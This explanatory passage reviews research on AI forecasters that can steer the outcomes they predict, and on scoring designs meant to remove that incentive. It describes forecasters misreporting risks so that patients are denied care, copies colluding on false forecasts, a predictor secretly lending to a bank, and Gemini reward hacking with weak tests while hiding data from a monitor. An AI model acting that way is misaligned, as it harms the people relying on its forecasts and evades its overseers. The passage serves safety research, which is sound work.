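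Something like the two-predictor case could arise with prediction markets. When Afifi and colleagues let models see the market price, all of the models moved their forecasts towards it and ended up with scores close to the market's. Han and colleagues' models can find market prices through web search. If traders also begin to copy AI forecasts, the models and traders will be learning from each other. Where people act on the price, the two could then settle on a forecast that is accurate mainly because people believed it.

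## Scoring forecasts so that influence earns nothing

Training on settled events hides the incentive to steer, but developers may eventually want to score forecasts that people have read. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this without rewarding the forecaster for its effect on the outcome.

### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a "counterfactual oracle", an AI that earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides an answer (an "erasure"), waits for the outcome, and scores the hidden forecast with a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and then read its answer.

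This oracle can't gain by starting a bank run, because it gets no reward for a forecast that depositors read, whether or not a run follows. It can be rewarded only for a forecast that stays hidden, which can't affect the bank. Its best answer is therefore the probability it actually assigns to a run if nobody reads the forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to forecast the profits of 26 made-up companies. When the system published a forecast, a company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. For example, a company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. (The only forecast that would have come true is 10.5.)

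An investor who wants to know the actual profit would find this oracle unhelpful. A health agency might prefer it, because knowing how many deaths to expect if nobody issues a warning would help it decide whether to issue one. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) similarly argues that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that end up preventing the outcomes they predict.

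A ten-year horizon makes the method hard to use. Turtel and colleagues trained their forecaster on 5,120 questions. To score that many hidden forecasts while hiding one answer in 100, a developer would have to ask 512,000 questions about 2036 and keep 5,120 of the answers sealed until then. Nobody could ask another oracle the sealed questions in the meantime, either. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the first oracle might expect people to do so, and forecast a world in which they read the second oracle's answer. It is hard to imagine a government going without a forecast for ten years, though it could easily do so for a week.

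Hidden forecasts also become a worse guide to the real world as the horizon grows, if influence grows with it. Suppose a bank has a 30 percent chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast, and each point of a published forecast above 20 percent adds α points to that chance. If α grows with the horizon as in the earlier worked example, publishing the oracle's answer of 30 percent raises the true chance to 31 percent at one year and about 34 percent at ten years.

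Some questions also require people to act without reading the answer. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work, the scoring rewards a useful answer only if someone tries the treatment when the answer is erased. A government asking about a ten-year policy would have to carry it out for ten years without seeing the forecast.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version in which erasures happen only inside the AI's model of the world. Nobody has to hide a real forecast or wait ten years, but the forecast's accuracy depends on the model's, and there are no real erasures to check it against. The forecast also still describes a world in which nobody reads it, which was Heitzig's objection to a similar safeguard for Scientist AI.

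Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that are unlikely to do harm. This does not prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, and Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against asking questions where naming an unlikely outcome could make it likely. If several such oracles each give part of an answer, the operators should settle one oracle's reward before consulting the next, so that the oracles can't combine harmless parts into a harmful whole. If each question took ten years to resolve, the operators would get only one part per decade.

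### Asking about each possible response

A forecast affects an outcome through people's responses, so a decision-maker can ask for a separate forecast for each response. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, officials order social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid cases is above 50 percent, and distancing always keeps cases low. No single forecast can be correct, but the pair of forecasts "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the officials do.

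This works only if the conditions block every route from the forecast to the outcome. If people also stay at home because they read the forecast, the number of cases without an official order still depends on the forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which variables can affect which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the conditions block all such routes.

Conditional forecasts are already common at long horizons. Boeken and colleagues mention the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which forecasts temperatures under different scenarios for air pollution. But the number of conditions can grow quickly with the horizon. If a central bank decides once a year whether to raise, hold or cut interest rates, a ten-year inflation forecast needs 59,049 versions, and these still leave out how the public reacts.

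Scoring is even harder because only the forecast for the chosen action can be checked. The expert in Othman and Sandholm's example exploits this to get the company to pick a project with a 25 percent chance of success over one with a 50 percent chance. This raises the expert's expected logarithmic score from −0.69 to −0.56.

Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved that if there is one expert and the company always picks the project that looks best, no symmetric score can stop the expert from gaining by steering the choice. A symmetric score treats all outcomes alike, so giving 80 percent to the outcome that occurs earns the same whether that outcome is success or failure. The worse project's failure is easier to predict than the better project's result, so an honest forecast for the worse project earns more. The expert can get the worse project chosen by understating the better one's chance of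 success.

Hudson shows how this could cause deaths. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70 percent. One group has a 90 percent risk without extra care and a 20 percent risk with it. If the unit asks for a single forecast, the one with the best quadratic score is exactly 70 percent, so these patients don't get the extra care.

Now suppose the unit asks for the risk with and without extra care and chooses whichever option looks safer. An expert who honestly reports 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it has an expected score of −0.16, because the patients get the extra care and their 20 percent risk leaves some uncertainty. An expert who falsely claims that extra care would raise the risk to 95 percent has an expected score of −0.09, because the patients don't get it and 90 percent of them die, as forecast.

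Chen and colleagues (2011) showed that a decision-maker can get honest forecasts by giving every action some chance of being chosen and dividing each score by the probability of the action taken. If the unit gives the treatment that looks worse a 1 percent chance, it multiplies the score by 100 whenever it picks that treatment. Both forecasts then count equally in the expected score, whichever treatment looks better, so the expert gains nothing by influencing the choice. But about one patient in 100 gets the treatment that the unit believes is worse.

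For ten-year forecasts, a government might have to spend the whole decade following a policy it believes is worse. Hudson doubts that people could commit to taking a sufficiently bad action because a random draw selected it. An expert who shares this doubt has no reason to be honest about that action.

The decision-maker can instead pay the expert according to how well things turn out. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a suitably scaled proper score to this payment can also make the expert's forecasts accurate. This could work for a company that cares only about profit. A government would first have to decide how much each outcome is worth, and then measure the results ten years later.

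### Making predictors compete

Hudson gets around Othman and Sandholm's result by using at least two predictors and scoring them against each other:

predictor's score = proper score of its own forecast − average proper score of the other predictors' forecasts

Both terms use the forecasts for the action actually taken. If that action has a more predictable outcome, an honest predictor's forecast scores better, but so do its rivals' honest forecasts, so the gain cancels. A predictor therefore gains only by being more accurate than its rivals.

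In the intensive care example, suppose the unit asks two predictors for forecasts and believes the more optimistic one for each option. Both honestly report a 90 percent risk without extra care. The table shows their expected scores for different forecasts of the risk with extra care.

| A's forecast with care | B's forecast with care | Extra care? | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Yes | 0 | 0 |
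| 95% | 20% | Yes | −0.56 | +0.56 |
| 95% | 95% | No | 0 | 0 |

If only one predictor gives a false forecast, it loses 0.56. If both give the same false forecast, the patients don't get extra care, but either predictor could gain 0.56 by switching to the honest forecast. An equilibrium is a situation in which no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts, so the bottom row is not an equilibrium.

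Hudson's main theorem generalizes this. Suppose all the predictors know the true probabilities and the decision-maker believes the most optimistic forecast for each action. Then in every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the action they would choose if they also knew the true probabilities, and every predictor is honest about that action. Honest forecasts for every action are always an equilibrium. A predictor gains nothing from a false forecast about an action the decision-maker doesn't take, but it may also lose nothing if the error is small.

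Hudson also proves that any symmetric score that achieves the same result for all possible preferences must subtract the other predictors' average score in this way. It can differ only by an added term that a predictor's own forecasts can't affect. Developers are therefore unlikely to create the right incentive by accident.

Instead of comparing every action separately, the decision-maker can divide the actions into two halves, ask what would happen if they chose from each half, keep the better half, and repeat. For the central bank's 59,049 possible plans, this takes at most 16 comparisons. But the method helps only with choices the bank controls, not with those made by depositors and investors.

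The same subtraction can correct the score of a single public forecast. In the bank example, the honest forecast is 60 percent and the influence is 0.4. Predictor A publishes 80 percent, which makes the true probability 68 percent. Predictor B sees A's forecast and gives a sealed forecast of 68 percent. A's expected quadratic score is −0.2320 and B's is −0.2176. Subtracting B's score from A's leaves −0.0144, which is A's error penalty. If A publishes 60 percent, the difference is zero, so the honest forecast now scores best. At a ten-year horizon, A's forecast is public immediately, but B's has to stay sealed for ten years, and neither predictor gets a score until then.

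(Group relative policy optimization does almost the same thing when all the forecasts in a group share one outcome, because subtracting the group's average is equivalent to subtracting the others' average, apart from a constant factor.)

### Shared knowledge and collusion

Competition works less well if one predictor knows more than the other. Suppose B knows nothing and always forecasts 50 percent, and the intensive care unit averages the two forecasts. B's quadratic score is always −0.25, so subtracting it doesn't change A's incentives. If A forecasts honestly, the patients get extra care and A's expected score is 0.09. If A instead claims that extra care raises the risk to 95 percent, the average forecast risk is 72.5 percent with extra care and 70 percent without. The unit therefore doesn't give extra care, and A's expected score rises to 0.16.

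Two copies of one model would have nearly the same information, but they might also coordinate easily. If preventing extra care served some other goal they shared, both could forecast 95 percent and each would still score zero. Competition prevents this only if each predictor tries to maximize its own score.

Cooperation between predictors can sometimes help, though. If the decision-maker averages the forecasts of three or more predictors, one honest predictor may not move the average enough to correct the others. Hudson shows that the theorem still holds in this case if groups of predictors can act together, because they can then jointly gain from correcting a dishonest one.

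The score also doesn't prevent a predictor from influencing the outcome by means other than its forecast. A predictor that could secretly lend money to the bank would gain by forecasting that the bank will survive and then making the loan, while its rival forecasts failure. A ten-year horizon gives it plenty of time to do this.

### Hudson's experiments

Hudson tested competition in a toy environment with eight possible actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated user with random preferences chose among the actions, favouring those with better forecast outcomes. Hudson deliberately rewarded steering by updating the predictor based on its effect on the user's choice as well as its accuracy.

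Without competition, the predictor became very accurate about the actions the user chose, partly because it steered the user towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. The steering reinforced itself, because the worse the forecast for an action became, the more the predictor gained by making sure the user didn't choose it.

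With competition, both accuracy across all actions and the user's results kept improving. Hudson tried having the predictor compete against an identical copy of itself, and against a slightly different forecast from the same network, produced by randomly switching off some of its neurons. The two versions prevented steering about equally well.

A second experiment started with a predictor that had already learned to steer. Competing against an identical copy reduced the steering about as well as training that ignored the forecast's effect on the user's choice. The difference between two identical scores is zero for every action, so changing the user's choice does not improve the predictor's score. Competing against a slightly different forecast worked faster and gave the user better results.

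Changing the scoring rule, using more than two predictors or training first on historical data made no major difference. But the environment was simple and had no time horizon. Hudson suggests testing the method in a more complex environment, preferably with real data.

### Holding the outcome fixed

Developers can also remove the reward for influence from the calculation that adjusts the forecast. For the quadratic score, the slope of the expected score as the forecast p changes is

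−2(p − f(p)) + α(2p − 1).

The left-hand part pushes the forecast towards the true probability, and the right-hand part is the gain from making the outcome more certain. In the bank example, the honest forecast is 60 percent and the influence is 0.4. At 60 percent, the left-hand part is zero and the right-hand part is 0.08, which pushes the forecast up. At 80 percent, the two parts are −0.24 and +0.24 and cancel, so an expert who maximizes the score forecasts 80 percent.

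Treating the outcome probability as fixed removes the right-hand part. Treutlein and Hudson call this a "stop gradient", because training no longer takes into account the forecast's effect on the outcome. Training can then settle only at fixed points.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that several other methods also lead to forecasts at or near a fixed point. In the setting they study, a forecaster's average regret approaches zero exactly when its average error does. A prediction market settles near a fixed point if each trader has only a small share of it. The single trader in the earlier example kept buying until the price reached 80 cents, but if ten traders hold equal shares of the contracts, none gains by buying more once the price is about 61 cents.

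If there are several fixed points, the one the forecaster reaches depends on chance. The bank has fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 percent. If a developer picks a starting forecast at random between 0 and 100 percent and keeps moving it towards the observed rate of runs, it has a 60 percent chance of settling at 10 percent and a 40 percent chance of settling at 90. Oesterheld and colleagues think leaving the choice to chance could be safer than letting an AI choose the fixed point for some purpose of its own, which seems right.

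Finding a fixed point by waiting for outcomes is very slow at long horizons. If a developer starts with a forecast of 50 percent for the bank whose only fixed point is 60 percent, and replaces the forecast with each observed rate, the next three forecasts are 56, 58.4 and 59.4 percent. It therefore takes three rounds to get within one point, or 30 years if each outcome takes ten. A forecaster that can model people's reactions could find the fixed point without waiting, as the Scientist AI design does, but its forecast would then depend on how good that model is.

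Boeken and colleagues propose scoring a forecast with an unbiased estimate of its error. This removes the reward for certainty from the score itself. For example, a newspaper could publish the same forecast p for two similar banks and use the score

−(p − y₁)(p − y₂),

where each y is 1 if that bank has a run and 0 if it doesn't. If the two outcomes are independent and both have probability q, the average score is −(p − q)², the error penalty alone. The limits on custom scores that Oesterheld and colleagues proved don't apply here, because those scores use only one outcome per forecast.

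The formula relies on the assumption that the banks' outcomes are independent. If the banks always fail or survive together, y₁ and y₂ are equal and the formula becomes the ordinary quadratic score, which rewards steering. A hospital with thousands of patients can find nearly independent cases, but a forecaster of world politics in 2036 has only one outcome to use.

### Scoring sooner

Developers could instead score a ten-year forecaster on something they can observe now. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes asking experts to forecast a proxy, an observable sign of how each action would turn out. A drug company choosing between two drugs could run a laboratory test on both and score the experts' forecasts of both results. The experts then can't avoid a penalty by getting the better drug rejected, so the company can simply choose the drug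 with the better forecast. It also gets the scores in weeks instead of years, but it may choose the wrong drug if the test is a poor guide to long-term effects.

A proxy that arrives soon can still be easy to influence. For example, a forecast of whether a bank will survive ten years might be scored using the bank's share price next month. Investors can react to the forecast within seconds, so the forecaster could have more influence on the share price than on the bank's survival.

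A forecast can also be scored by a judge's current opinion of it instead of by the outcome. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on tasks other than forecasting. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward an action for its effect on later rewards. Their method rewards each action only for its immediate result plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. That estimate must not depend on what the action actually causes.

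In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code itself. The training checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough, so under the ordinary method the model learned to write simple tests that almost any code would pass. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on better tests. With the new method, it earned lower rewards but wrote much better code. In another experiment, ordinary training taught the model to hide an applicant's nationality in its notes on a loan application, where a monitor would not notice it but the model could use it later. The new method prevented this too.

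This kind of scoring should stop a forecaster from giving a bad forecast now to make a later one easier, as some of the learners in Krueger and colleagues' experiments did. It doesn't stop a forecaster from misleading the judge in a single answer. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the unwanted plans could return if the judge's approval depended on real outcomes. They expect models trained with their method to perform somewhat worse, because a model can't learn a good strategy that the judge doesn't recognize as good. They don't recommend the method for current systems.

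Whether it is better to score forecasts with a judge or against the real outcome may depend on the horizon. Suppose the only honest forecast for a bank is 60 percent at every horizon, but the judge thinks the right forecast is 70 percent and the forecaster learns to agree. The table compares this forecaster with one that maximizes its quadratic score on the real outcome, using the gradual influence from the earlier worked example.

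| Horizon | Forecast scored on outcome | True probability | Forecast scored by judge | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 61% | 60% | 70% | 61% |
| 5 years | 70% | 63% | 70% | 63% |
| 10 years | 100% | 78% | 70% | 64% |

At one year, scoring on the outcome is clearly better, because the judge's mistake matters more than the small reward for steering. At five years the two methods give the same result, and at ten years scoring by the judge is much better. This assumes that the other forecaster fully exploits its influence and, optimistically, that the judge is no worse at ten-year questions than at one-year questions.

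### What developers have tried on large models

Most tests on large language models use methods that hide the incentive to steer outcomes rather than remove it. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), for example, trained models on news questions that had already resolved, using five proper scoring rules as rewards. All five reward honesty in theory, but they produced forecasters that behaved differently. So even a score that removes the incentive to steer may not determine what a model learns from limited training.

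| Method | What happens to the incentive to steer | Tried on large language models? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on resolved questions | Hidden | Yes, often |
| Scoring only unread forecasts | Removed if the forecasts stay unread | Only on small models, with next-day questions |
| Conditional forecasts from one expert | Moved to the choice of action, unless every action has some chance | Apparently not |
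| Competing predictors | Removed if they know the same things and don't coordinate | Apparently not, only in a toy environment |
| Holding the outcome fixed | Removed from each adjustment, but selection between models can restore it | Yes, but mostly on past data |
| Scoring by a judge | Replaced by an incentive to impress the judge | Yes |

The next-day questions come from Han and colleagues' FutureWorld, which stores its forecasts unread until it scores them. The judge's row includes Chai and colleagues' DeepForecaster and the Gemini experiments. Of these two projects, only DeepForecaster made forecasts, and neither tested whether published forecasts influenced events.

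Competition may be the easiest untried method to test next, because developers who use group relative policy optimization would only have to publish one forecast per question and score the whole group on the outcome that follows.
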